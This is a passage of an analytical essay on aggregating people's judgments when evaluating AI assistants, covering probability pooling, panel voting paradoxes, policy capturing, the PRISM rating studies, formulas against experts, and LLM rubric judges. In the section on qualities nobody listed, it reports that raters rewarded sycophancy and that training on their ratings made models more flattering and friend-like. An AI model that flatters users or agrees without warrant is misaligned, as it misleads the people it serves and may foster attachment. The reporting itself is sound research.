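Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also determines how the group sets the others. The proof starts with an event that every member thinks has an even chance. Each member is indifferent between getting outcome A if the event happens and B if it doesn't, and getting B if it happens and A if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so it also gives the event an even chance. The proof then shows that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of the members' probabilities for that event. The theorem allows a dictator, who would have a weight of 1. Guaranteeing every member a positive weight requires further conditions.

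Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that averaged beliefs respond badly to evidence. In his version of the duel, either the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man gives these possibilities 85, 5 and 10 percent, and the second gives them 15, 15 and 70 percent. Both then learn that there is no better weapon. If an analyst averages their original beliefs and then updates the result, the first man has an 83 percent chance of winning. If the analyst lets each man update and then averages, the chance is 72 percent. With the values in the example, the group favors the duel under one method and opposes it under the other.

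Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group can avoid this only by averaging values in the ordinary way and combining beliefs geometrically. With equal weights, the analyst multiplies the two men's probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The first man's chance is then 80 percent whether the analyst combines the beliefs before or after the news. But a member who gives a possibility zero probability can rule it out for everyone. The method also doesn't help the content filter, which still has an even chance of being strict and a total of 0.

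He also points out that the restricted condition still allows spurious agreement indirectly, because people can agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, gives an example about two investors that applies equally well to AI security. Suppose an attack succeeds only if it gets past both an input filter and an output filter, which fail independently.

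| | Gets past the input filter | Gets past the output filter | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Reviewer 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average for each filter | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If the limit is 10 percent, both reviewers would pass the system, but a group that averages their estimates for each filter would fail it. Averaging their beliefs about every combination of events, as Gilboa and colleagues' theorem requires, gives 9 percent, while Dietrich's method gives 25 percent. The reviewers' agreement on 9 percent is weak evidence for that figure, because the attack succeeds 81 percent of the time if each is right about the filter they distrust and 1 percent of the time if each is right about the filter they trust.

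### Voting on each criterion or on the whole system

Panels that vote can have the same difficulty without using probabilities. Suppose three judges will approve a system only if it is both honest and safe.

| | Honest? | Safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The system passes on honesty and on safety, each by two votes to one, so a panel that votes on each criterion approves it, but a panel that votes on the system as a whole rejects it by the same margin. List and Pettit distinguish this problem from that of combining people's rankings of options. When issues are interconnected, the group needs a consistent set of judgments, and majority votes on each issue may not produce one.

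With a third criterion, such as fairness, all three judges can reject a system that passes every criterion by two votes to one. This happens when each judge thinks the system fails on a different criterion. Nehring shows that a stricter voting rule can prevent this. With three criteria, the panel has to require more than two thirds of the votes on each. On a panel of nine, that means at least seven votes. If all three criteria pass, at most two judges reject the system on each, so at most six reject it overall and at least three approve of it.

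The remedy works because the system has to meet every criterion. If it has to meet only two out of three, majority voting on each criterion never overrules a unanimous panel. But if it has to meet two or three out of four, any rule that decides each criterion separately will sometimes overrule a unanimous panel, unless it lets one judge decide everything.

Dividing the work among specialists creates another version of the conflict. Suppose one team decides whether a system is honest and another decides whether it is safe. The honesty team thinks the system is honest but unsafe, and the safety team thinks it is safe but dishonest. Each team passes the system on its own criterion, so the system passes the evaluation even though both teams would have rejected it. Nehring proves that this can happen whenever two criteria have no judge in common. It may still be the right result if the honesty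 team knows too little about safety for its doubts about safety to count.

Weighted sums don't have this problem when everyone uses the same weights. Averaging the judges' scores on each attribute and then adding the weighted averages gives the same total as adding each judge's weighted scores and then averaging. The conflict comes from rules such as "only if both", so it returns when an evaluator sets a minimum level for each attribute.

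### Which verdict should stand

One argument for voting on the criteria is that the overall vote depends on how the doubts are distributed among the judges. Suppose Judge 2 had no doubts and Judge 3 doubted both honesty and safety. Each criterion would still pass by two votes to one, but now the system would too. If the two criteria are independent, it's hard to see why it should matter whether the doubts belong to one judge or two. A verdict on the criteria also gives the developer reasons. If a system passes on honesty and safety but fails overall, its developer can't tell what to fix.

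Error rates give each side something. Suppose each judge is right about each criterion 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| The system is really | Approved by votes on the criteria | Approved by votes on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and safe | 80% | 70% |
| Honest but unsafe | 9% | 7% |
| Neither | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the criteria approves more good systems and slightly more bad ones. A panel that is most concerned about unsafe systems can require a unanimous vote on safety, which cuts the 9 percent to less than 1 percent. But it would then approve only 46 percent of the good systems.

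Nehring thinks the answer depends on whose decision it is. If two investors are risking their own money and both expect to lose it, making them invest on the basis of a combined estimate is paternalistic. If they are trustees managing a child's money, their preferences don't matter in themselves. Their judgments are only evidence, and the best summary of that evidence may differ from the conclusion each of them reached. Nehring admits this is odd, because either trustee acting alone would be right to refuse the same investment.

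By this reasoning, nurses choosing an assistant for their own use should vote on the assistant itself. A public body that certifies systems for other people is more like the trustees, and its verdict on the criteria should normally stand. I would make an exception when every judge rejects a system that passes every criterion, because they may all have noticed a fault the criteria don't cover. The panel should ask them why they rejected it before publishing anything.

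### Rankings by group, break-even weights or one agreed set

An evaluator who doesn't want to hide disagreement can publish a separate ranking for each group of stakeholders. The averages showed only that B came first, but the separate rankings are A, C, B for the administrator and B, C, A for her colleague. Readers can see that C is neither person's last choice, which might matter to a hospital that needs both of them to accept the result.

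Evaluators can easily divide stakeholders into the wrong groups. Mitic and colleagues recruited people from across the political spectrum and found almost no relation between their politics and the value they put first. Separate results for progressives and conservatives would have looked much alike and hidden the split in priorities just as the average did, while grouping people by their first priority reveals it.

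Reporting by group also shows which groups fare badly when the average is good. Mitic and colleagues imagined a developer who offers three systems, each devoted as far as possible to one value. They measured a user's loss as the weight the user gives their favorite value minus the weight they give whichever of the three offered values they favor most.

| Values on offer | Average loss | Average loss in the worst-off group |
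|---|---|---|
| Safety, honesty, autonomy | 0.032 | 0.215 |
| Honesty, autonomy, equity | 0.045 | 0.093 |

Offering one system each for safety, honesty and autonomy gives the lowest possible average loss, but people who put equity first lose heavily, and they are too few to affect the average much. This calculation assumes that someone who cares slightly more about safety than honesty is best served by a system devoted to safety. If people instead want a system close to their own profile, the best pair of single-value systems does far worse than the default behavior of 23 existing models. The advice about which systems to build therefore depends on the first assumption, although the warning that an average can hide heavy losses in a small group does not.

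The evaluator can also report break-even weights and how many stakeholders fall on each side. Suppose five people all give errors a weight of 0.2. Three of them put 0.46 on harmful help and two put 0.30. The average is about 0.40, which favors B, although three of the five prefer A. Neither result is a mistake. They differ because only the average takes account of how strongly people feel. The count is harder to manipulate, because an administrator who already prefers A can't change it by claiming a weight of 0.6. The evaluator should also report how many people are close to the break-even weight, because weights can change from one session to the next. With ten attributes, however, there is no single break-even weight to report, and readers will need a tool that lets them enter their own weights.

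Neither report lets people learn from one another, which is the best reason to have them meet. Mongin describes an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, privately look at it and put it back. They then estimate the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose 5 percent of the balls are white and both people draw one. Each answers 5 percent, the chance that the other also drew white, so the average is 5 percent too. But anyone who understands the setup and hears both answers, including the two people themselves, can work out that both balls were white and the number is certainly even.

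The parent and the novelist would also discover that they expect opposite things as soon as they explained why they wanted the filter. So stakeholders should discuss the facts before anyone combines their views. Discussion may help less with disagreements about weights. The administrator and her colleague already agree on the facts, and if the hospital presses them to settle on 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it will have weights that neither believes in. Senior staff may also get their way because they are senior.

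The evaluator can reduce the pressure by asking each person for weights in private after the discussion. If the hospital can buy only one assistant, it will still need a rule for combining those weights, and it should choose the rule before anyone knows which assistant each rule would favor.

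## What overall human ratings reward

So far, the hospital's panel members have supplied weights by answering questions about tradeoffs, but an analyst can also try to recover weights from overall ratings. Suppose the administrator rates a few dozen assistants out of 100 without using a formula, and the analyst finds the equation that best predicts her ratings from the three measurements. In that equation, the predicted rating falls by 5 points for each percentage point of harmful help, 1.5 points for each percentage point of wrongful refusals and 2 points for each percentage point of factual errors. Across the full ranges of 10, 20 and 10 percentage points, the rating falls by 50, 30 and 20 points, which match the weights she stated. If they didn't match, the analyst would have to find out why.

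### The lens model and policy capturing

Psychologists call this procedure policy capturing. It grew out of the lens model, which Egon Brunswik devised to explain perception. In this model, a person can't directly observe the thing they want to judge, such as a patient's intelligence or the truth of an answer, so they infer it from visible cues. Each cue has some real connection with the hidden quality, and the judge gives each cue some weight. The judge's accuracy depends on how closely those weights match the real connections, how consistently the judge applies them, and how well the cues predict the quality.

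Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinicians in 1955. His student Todd had asked ten of them to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. As Dhami and Mumpower report, Hammond fitted a weighted sum of cues to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients, then used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between predictions and judgments was 0.85. The clinicians' estimates matched the patients' IQ scores much less closely, with a median correlation of 0.47.

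Even if a regression fits a clinician's judgments well, that doesn't prove the clinician adds up the cues. Hammond later admitted that he had overemphasized regression as a model of how people combine information, and other researchers have since described judgments about as well with rules that may use only one cue. An ethical evaluation also has no equivalent of the patient's IQ score, so the analyst can't check a judge's weights against a correct answer.

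Correlated cues make the weights harder to interpret. If the administrator rated only Assistants A, B and C, she would give them 60, 54 and 57. Someone who started at 63, subtracted 1.5 points for each percentage point of harmful help and ignored everything else would give the same ratings, so no regression on them could distinguish the two people. This happens because, among these three assistants, the rate of harmful help determines the other two rates.

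Partly correlated cues cause a smaller problem. Suppose a reader gives an answer 4 points for each correct statement and 2 points for each sentence, and the two counts vary equally from answer to answer.

| | Counts uncorrelated | Counts correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Points per sentence, from a regression on both counts | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation between number of sentences and rating | 0.45 | 0.76 |
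| Points per correct statement, if the analyst leaves out sentences | 4 | 5 |

If the analyst goes by the correlation, length looks far more important in the second column, even though the reader hasn't changed. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw regression weight, here 2 points per sentence, because it stays the same when the correlations between cues change. But the last row shows that the raw weight is right only if the analyst has measured the other cues that matter.

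Policy-capturing studies typically find that people use about three cues. Some of these studies count a cue as used only if its weight is statistically significant. Beckstead (2023), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, warns that such a test can miss cues the judge did use. A small set of ratings may therefore make a judge appear to use fewer cues than she does.

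### Stated priorities and rated answers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the weights in people's ratings with their stated priorities. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important several attributes of an AI's responses were to them, from 0 to 100. The analysis uses seven of these attributes: factuality, helpfulness, good writing, safety, creativity, coverage of different viewpoints, and agreement with the participant's own values. Participants then wrote their own prompts. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a 100-point scale. In all, 1,396 participants rated 29,347 answers from 21 models.

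The analysis compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A generous participant or an easy question raises all the ratings in a conversation, so neither affects the comparison. The regression also adjusts for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

Chen and colleagues first measured the seven attributes with text proxies, which a program can calculate from the words of an answer. For "factual and informative" they counted numbers and capitalized words, and for "safe" they counted phrases of caution, such as advice to see a professional. They also measured five features that the survey did not ask about. The table gives the change in rating for a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features.

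| Feature | What it was meant to measure | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Not in the survey | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | Not in the survey | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Not in the survey | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as repetition | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | Safety | +0.05 |

The five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies did. Length had the strongest association with ratings. Better models writing longer answers can't fully explain this, because the regression controls for the model. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, they still tended to prefer the longer one, though the association was weaker.

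But a longer answer may also contain more of what people want, especially in this dataset. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same participants, explains that the models were told to stay under 50 words. The median answer was 57 words, and about 13 percent of answers stopped mid-sentence. Another 50 words could easily have improved such an answer. We can't infer from the result whether people would prefer 900 words to 600 from a model released in 2026.

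When attributes were measured with the text proxies, people who cared more about an attribute rewarded it hardly any more than others did. When a participant's relative importance rating for an attribute was one standard deviation higher, the weight on its proxy was 0.09 points higher on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

People in the survey also rated each attribute's importance without being given a range for how much answers might differ on it, so an attribute they called important could have little effect when all four answers were equally good on it. But that doesn't readily explain why people who cared more about an attribute didn't reward it more than others did, since everyone rated answers from the same 21 models.

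Chen and colleagues then replaced the proxies with other participants' perceptions. After each conversation, participants had rated how safe, factual and so on their chosen answer was. A model's safety profile is the average safety rating it received from other participants. The researchers built the profiles from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

With these profiles, the average increase was 0.93 points instead of 0.09. People who put a relatively high priority on safety gave higher ratings to models that others had found safe, even though they didn't reward cautionary phrases. When the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average effect fell to −0.06, so participants were responding to something more specific than a model's general quality.

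The match is real but modest, and part of it may come from how the researchers built the profiles. Each profile averages many people's impressions, which removes much of the noise that remains in a word count. The profiles also cover only answers that participants had chosen. Across the 21 models, the seven profiles had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another.

Participants' comments about length were more revealing. Participants left free-text comments after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues searched them for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so the requests weren't just comments on the answers people had just rated. Extrapolating from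 this pattern suggests that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length almost no weight, but the estimate is rough because the search missed about four out of five requests.

### Predicting one person's ratings

Participants also differed in stable ways. If their weights on length follow a bell curve, about one in ten prefers shorter answers. But identifying those people from their ratings is very difficult with a median of six conversations each. By comparison, Todd's clinicians had each judged 39 patients before Hammond tried to predict their judgments. When the researchers estimated each participant's weights twice, from two random halves of the conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that differences of the estimated size would produce correlations almost as low, so the result doesn't mean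 that everyone wants the same thing.

Personal information did little to improve predictions. A model based on everyone's ratings ranked 65.8 percent of answer pairs in the same order as the participant. Adding what a person had written about length and formatting raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 800. Adding stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and adding demographic information made predictions worse. A stronger model of everyone's ratings, which could represent nonlinear relationships and combinations of features, improved accuracy by 1.11 percentage points without any personal information.

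A developer who wants to predict the next click should therefore improve the general model first. But an evaluator may want to know how much the administrator cares about refusals, and a weight can reflect that correctly even if it barely improves predictions of her ratings.

### Why stated and captured weights differ

One explanation is that people don't know what drives their judgments. Todd's clinicians couldn't accurately state the weights they used. If the administrator says she wants accuracy but unknowingly rewards length, her stated weights will predict her ratings badly, yet they may still describe what she wants from an assistant. The analyst should show her both sets of weights and let her decide which to keep. Dhami and Mumpower describe research in which people were fairly good at picking out their own policy from a set, so she may recognize her weights more easily than she can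 state them.

People can also have much better insight than this explanation suggests. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or between movies, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. Decision scientists who read a description of the task with homes had predicted 0.44. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices.

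Some of this accuracy came from people who used only one attribute and just had to name it, but the correlations remained between 0.52 and 0.82 without them. The task was also easier than rating answers from an AI. Morris and colleagues listed the nine attributes for every option, whereas nobody in PRISM was told when one answer was 40 percent longer than another.

A second explanation is that the researchers measured the wrong thing. They used the count of numbers and capitalized words to measure factuality, but that count had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was. If so, the stated weights may be good, and the evaluator should keep them and replace the performance scores. A hospital that multiplied the administrator's weight on safety by a count of cautionary phrases would get a bad ranking even if it had elicited the weight carefully.

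The third possibility is that people want different things in different conversations. In PRISM, length counted for more when people wrote about controversial topics, similarity to the prompt counted for less, and the penalty for refusals and disclaimers was 1.18 points smaller than in open-ended conversations. A single set of weights would then be wrong for many uses even if people had perfect insight and the measurements were sound. The hospital would need to ask for separate weights for, say, drug doses and discharge letters. (If people also construct some preferences only when asked, separate questions won't remove all the inconsistency.)

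Chen and colleagues' results give the most support to poor measurement as an explanation, since changing the measure changed the answer. They also show clearly that context matters. They can't rule out poor insight, because there were too few conversations per person to estimate individual weights well enough to compare them with what each person had said. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies the attributes and the surface features separately and asks people about both before they rate anything.

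### The same participants two years later

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries. Each saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The share of participants who used language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 percent since 2023, so a lack of new experience doesn't explain the agreement.

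People easily agree with general statements they wrote themselves, though, and nearly half of the participants made some edit when they had the chance. The result also concerns descriptions in words, and people could keep the same general aims for two years while their answers about particular cases changed from week to week, as participants' answers did in the kidney allocation study.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether training a model on one person's ratings helps. Participants talked to four versions of an AI model without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, a version trained on everyone's 2023 ratings scored 4.33 points higher than the original model, and a version that also adapted to the individual scored 5.78 points higher. A version given a written description of the participant scored 3.61 points lower than the original. Training on everyone's ratings alone therefore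 produced three quarters of the individually adapted version's gain.

This result, based on new ratings, agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that personal information adds little. But both studies used the same small set of 2023 conversations to infer people's preferences, so neither shows how much a longer history would help.

Length explains part of the improvement. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model, and every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. When the researchers controlled for length, the advantage of the version trained on everyone's ratings shrank considerably. The individually trained version kept a significant advantage, so it had probably learned something about people besides how long they like answers to be.

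### Whether choices can be pooled

If six conversations are too few to estimate one person's weights, researchers can pool many people's judgments, or one person's judgments from many situations, but the pooled weights may not describe anyone. An additive model also can't represent intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ratings of four answers can't reveal such a cycle, because four numbers can always be put in order, so researchers have to look for cycles in choices between pairs.

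In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with five language models instead of people. Each model read pairs of short descriptions, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying exam answers, and said which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven moral principles at six levels of severity. Presenting every pair in both orders produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

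A single ranking of the principles fitted the choices in 36 of the 60 sets, but only weakly, meaning that the model followed the ranking at least half the time on every pair. The model followed it at least 90 percent of the time on every pair in only 8 sets. A mixture of different rankings fitted 13 sets. But when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a single ranking, which was nearly the same for all four. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the separate sets.

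The researchers had to turn off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities of their answers, so models that reason before answering might do better. But the problem with averaging is mathematical and would affect human choices just as much. In this hypothetical example, which uses numbers from their paper, two judges repeatedly choose between values.

| | Honesty over safety | Safety over fairness | Honesty over fairness |
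|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Judge 2 | 20% | 90% | 0% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% |

Judge 1 ranks honesty first, then safety, then fairness. Judge 2 ranks safety first, then fairness, then honesty. The average puts honesty above safety, safety above fairness and fairness above honesty, which is a cycle even though each judge's ranking is clear. Averaging can also hide cycles. If one judge's choices form a cycle and another's form the same cycle in reverse, every pair averages to 50 percent, which looks like a harmless mixture of rankings.

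People may do better than the models. Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, tested the moral choices of 28 individuals and found that each person's choices fitted both a single ranking with errors and a mixture of rankings. A version that allowed very few errors fitted poorly. These results are more encouraging than those of Mitic and colleagues, who found cycles in the choices of most of the consistent participants, though their count did not allow for errors.

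Pooling is therefore safest when the analyst checks that each person's choices fit a ranking, allowing for some noise, before combining people's weights. That takes many more judgments per person than PRISM collected. Without those judgments, an analyst can still report that longer answers received higher ratings on average, but shouldn't present that average pattern as any participant's policy.

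### Qualities nobody listed

The best reason to keep collecting overall ratings is still that people can notice what a list leaves out. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of the PRISM ratings, the twelve features, the identity of the model and the position on the screen together explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings of answers to the same prompt. Some of the rest comes from carelessness and passing mood, but some may reflect tact, wit or good sense, which no program had counted.

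An equation that Hammond and his colleagues developed for the lens model offers a first check. Applied to two judges who rate the same answers, it becomes

agreement = G × R₁ × R₂ + C × √(1 − R₁²) × √(1 − R₂²)

Here agreement is the correlation between the two judges' ratings. R₁ and R₂ are the correlations between each judge's actual ratings and those predicted by a weighted sum of the listed attributes. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and C is the correlation between the parts of the ratings that the predictions miss.

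Suppose R₁ and R₂ are both 0.8, G is 1, and the judges' ratings correlate at 0.82. The listed attributes account for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of that. The remaining 0.18 must equal C × 0.36, so C is 0.5. If the unexplained parts were random error, C would be near zero. The judges are probably responding to something they both noticed, though the analyst should first check whether the judges are combining the listed attributes in a way a weighted sum can't represent.

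A high C could reflect either a quality of the answers or a bias the judges share, since two judges who both like long answers will also agree. Controlling for length isn't enough to solve this. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score answers on several traits from 1 to 10, then compared those scores with participants' ratings, holding length constant. Each extra point for specific, tailored content was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher. But ratings were also 2.25 points higher for each extra point for sycophancy, meaning flattery and unwarranted agreement, and 1.11 points higher for each extra point for acting like a friend. Training on people's ratings had increased all three traits.

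To tell these apart, the evaluator has to identify the feature and change nothing else. Suppose two assistants both refuse a nurse's question about a lethal dose, and judges consistently prefer the refusal that gives the hospital pharmacist's phone number. The evaluator can add the number to other refusals and remove it from this one. If ratings rise when she adds it and fall when she removes it, she can ask the judges whether they want it to count, and check whether nurses who see it get an answer sooner. If both are true, the number is a quality and belongs on the list of attributes.

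Padding should fail the same tests. If judges rate a repetitive answer above a version without the repetition, few of them will defend that preference once they see the two side by side, and the reader learns nothing extra. Flattery is harder to detect, because people may enjoy it even when they recognize it, and its harms may appear only later. Kirk and colleagues cite research that links sycophantic AI to less considerate behavior toward others, and repeated use of friend-like AI to emotional attachment, but their own experiment lasted under an hour and couldn't measure either. An evaluator who suspects such harms has to follow users for weeks.

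Judges sometimes still disagree after seeing the evidence. For example, some patients want an assistant to be warm, and others find warmth from a machine unpleasant. The evaluator should then measure warmth as a separate attribute and ask each group how much weight it gives to warmth.

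## Decomposed and holistic scoring compared

Suppose the hospital's panel reads the assistants' answers and prefers C, while the weighted sum puts A first. Which method did better depends on what "better" means. Most studies check whether a method's scores match people's overall ratings. Others check whether different judges reach the same result, or whether the scores predict later outcomes, such as nurses giving up on the assistant. A hospital may also want a result whose parts its critics can examine and dispute.

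Matching overall ratings is the easiest of these to check, but it can't show that decomposed scoring improves on the ratings. The ratings would get a perfect mark by definition, so any departure from them counts as an error, even if it corrects a mistake. Suppose quality and length are uncorrelated and vary equally from answer to answer, and people's overall rating is 0.8 × quality + 0.6 × length. An evaluator then compares two scoring methods:

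| Method | Correlation with overall ratings | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 × quality + 0.8 × length | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The evaluator would choose the second method, which rewards length even more than the raters did. The raters in PRISM did favor longer answers. The comparison is still useful for finding cases to examine. If a weighted sum and a panel give one assistant very different scores, somebody should read its answers to find out why.

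Agreement between judges shows that a result doesn't depend on who did the grading, though the judges may all be wrong in the same way. Later outcomes are the best check on factual predictions, but they can't show how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. The hospital can test openness to challenge directly by giving the results to a nurse who objects to them and seeing whether she can find the number she disputes, change it and recalculate the ranking.

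### Formulas against experts

The longest line of research judges the two methods by later outcomes. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared how accurately clinicians and formulas combined information about a person into a prediction. The outcomes included success in training, breaking parole and recovery from mental illness. In all but one of the 16 to 20 studies Meehl found, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate.

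Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 such studies and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 percent. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners. In its most rigorous set of comparisons, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate.

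The difference is larger in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found that formulas' predictions correlated at 0.44 with later job performance and experts' predictions at 0.28. Squaring those figures shows that the formulas' predictions accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in performance and the experts' for about 8 percent. The formulas predicted performance better even when the experts knew the job and the organization and had extra information about the applicants.

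Consistency explains part of this. A formula always gives the same result for the same facts, whereas a person with sensible weights applies them a little differently each time, and that randomness lowers the correlation between the person's judgments and anything they are compared with.

But the parole board in such a study can find out whether the prisoner reoffended. The studies give the hospital a good reason to use a formula to predict how many nurses will stop using an assistant. They don't test whether using a weighted sum leads to better moral verdicts, because the formulas they tested predicted events rather than making moral judgments.

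Meehl also supplied the best argument for letting people overrule a formula. A formula will predict that a professor who goes to the cinema every week will go this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict otherwise. Such exceptions are hard to recognize. Kuncel and colleagues' experts had more information than the formulas and still did worse, which suggests that people often treat ordinary details as decisive.

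### Equal and random weights

Robyn Dawes found that very crude weights can be enough for a formula. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared the predictions of human judges with several weighted sums of the same information. He chose the weights for one sum at random, fixing only their direction so that better test scores always counted in a student's favor. The table gives correlations with the actual outcome.

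| What they predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did better than the average judge. Equal weights also beat regression for both groups of students, because a regression on a small group partly fits chance patterns in that group. The personality data covered 861 patients, which was enough for regression to produce better weights than equal ones.

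Dawes concluded that choosing the right information, and knowing which direction is good, matters much more than the exact weights. That would be welcome news for a hospital whose staff can't agree on weights, but it depends on how the attributes are correlated. Suppose several attributes vary equally, each pair has the same correlation ρ, and two people give them weights a and b that each add up to 1. The covariance of their totals is

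(1 − ρ) × Σaᵢbᵢ + ρ

The ρ at the end is the same whatever weights anyone chooses. When ρ is high, it makes up most of the covariance, so everybody's totals rise and fall together. When ρ is negative, it subtracts from what the two people have in common, and their weights matter more. If the administrator (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and her colleague (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) apply their weights to three such attributes, their totals have these correlations:

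| Correlation between each pair of attributes | Administrator and equal weights | Administrator and colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Students with good grades tend to have good test scores too, so Dawes's student data resemble the top row. Assistants A, B and C are an extreme case of conflict. The administrator's totals for them have a perfect negative correlation with her colleague's, and equal weights give all three the same total.

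Conflict between attributes is also likely to increase as an evaluation proceeds. A sensible hospital will first discard any assistant that another one matches or beats on every attribute. If the only attributes are harmful help and wrongful refusals, then in any remaining pair, one assistant will give less harmful help and the other will make fewer wrongful refusals, even if assistants that did well on one attribute tended to do well on the other in the full list. Rough weights may therefore be good enough to separate good assistants from bad ones, but they are a poor way to choose among those that remain.

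### One mark or a list of answers

Recent studies of AI grading use several kinds of rubric and mostly measure agreement, either with human labels or between judges. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish holistic rubrics, which produce one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes/no question.

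*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared holistic with yes/no grading on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Sixteen models wrote replies, and three LLM judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) graded them. In holistic grading, a judge consulted a checklist and then gave the reply one mark from 1 to 10. In yes/no grading, the judge answered about 13 questions per conversation, and a model's score was the share of all the questions it passed.

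The two judges who differed most put only 7 of the 16 models in the same place when they gave single marks, but 14 when they answered yes/no questions. Overall agreement improved only slightly, with the average rank correlation between judges rising from 0.986 to 0.998. Still, with single marks, the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two ranked GPT-5.2 first.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues then filtered out 4,512 of the 12,920 questions, after which all three judges agreed on every rank and the average gap between neighboring models grew by 47 percent. Some filters removed questions that every model passed or every model failed. Others removed questions that got unstable answers, or questions that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. Removing questions of this last kind assumes the ranking is already right. The gaps widened mostly because the total number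 of questions shrank. A model's score is the number of questions it passes divided by the total, so removing 4,512 questions that don't separate the models at all would widen every gap by 54 percent.

The perfect agreement doesn't show that the ranking is correct, either. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions after being given sample answers from itself and two other models, and it was also one of the 16 competitors. If the questions suit the answers GPT-5.2 tends to give, all three judges will agree on a ranking that favors it. The validation used no human ratings, which could have exposed such a bias.

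LLM judges share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested four automatic judges on 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven public benchmarks. Three were LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), and the fourth was Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written reasons. They divided the pairs into nine sets, seven of which used mainly graded scales. On all seven, the automatic judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For one set of assistant replies, their average agreement was 0.66 with each other and 0.31 with people, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When Jev was confidently wrong on these seven sets, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

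### One criterion at a time

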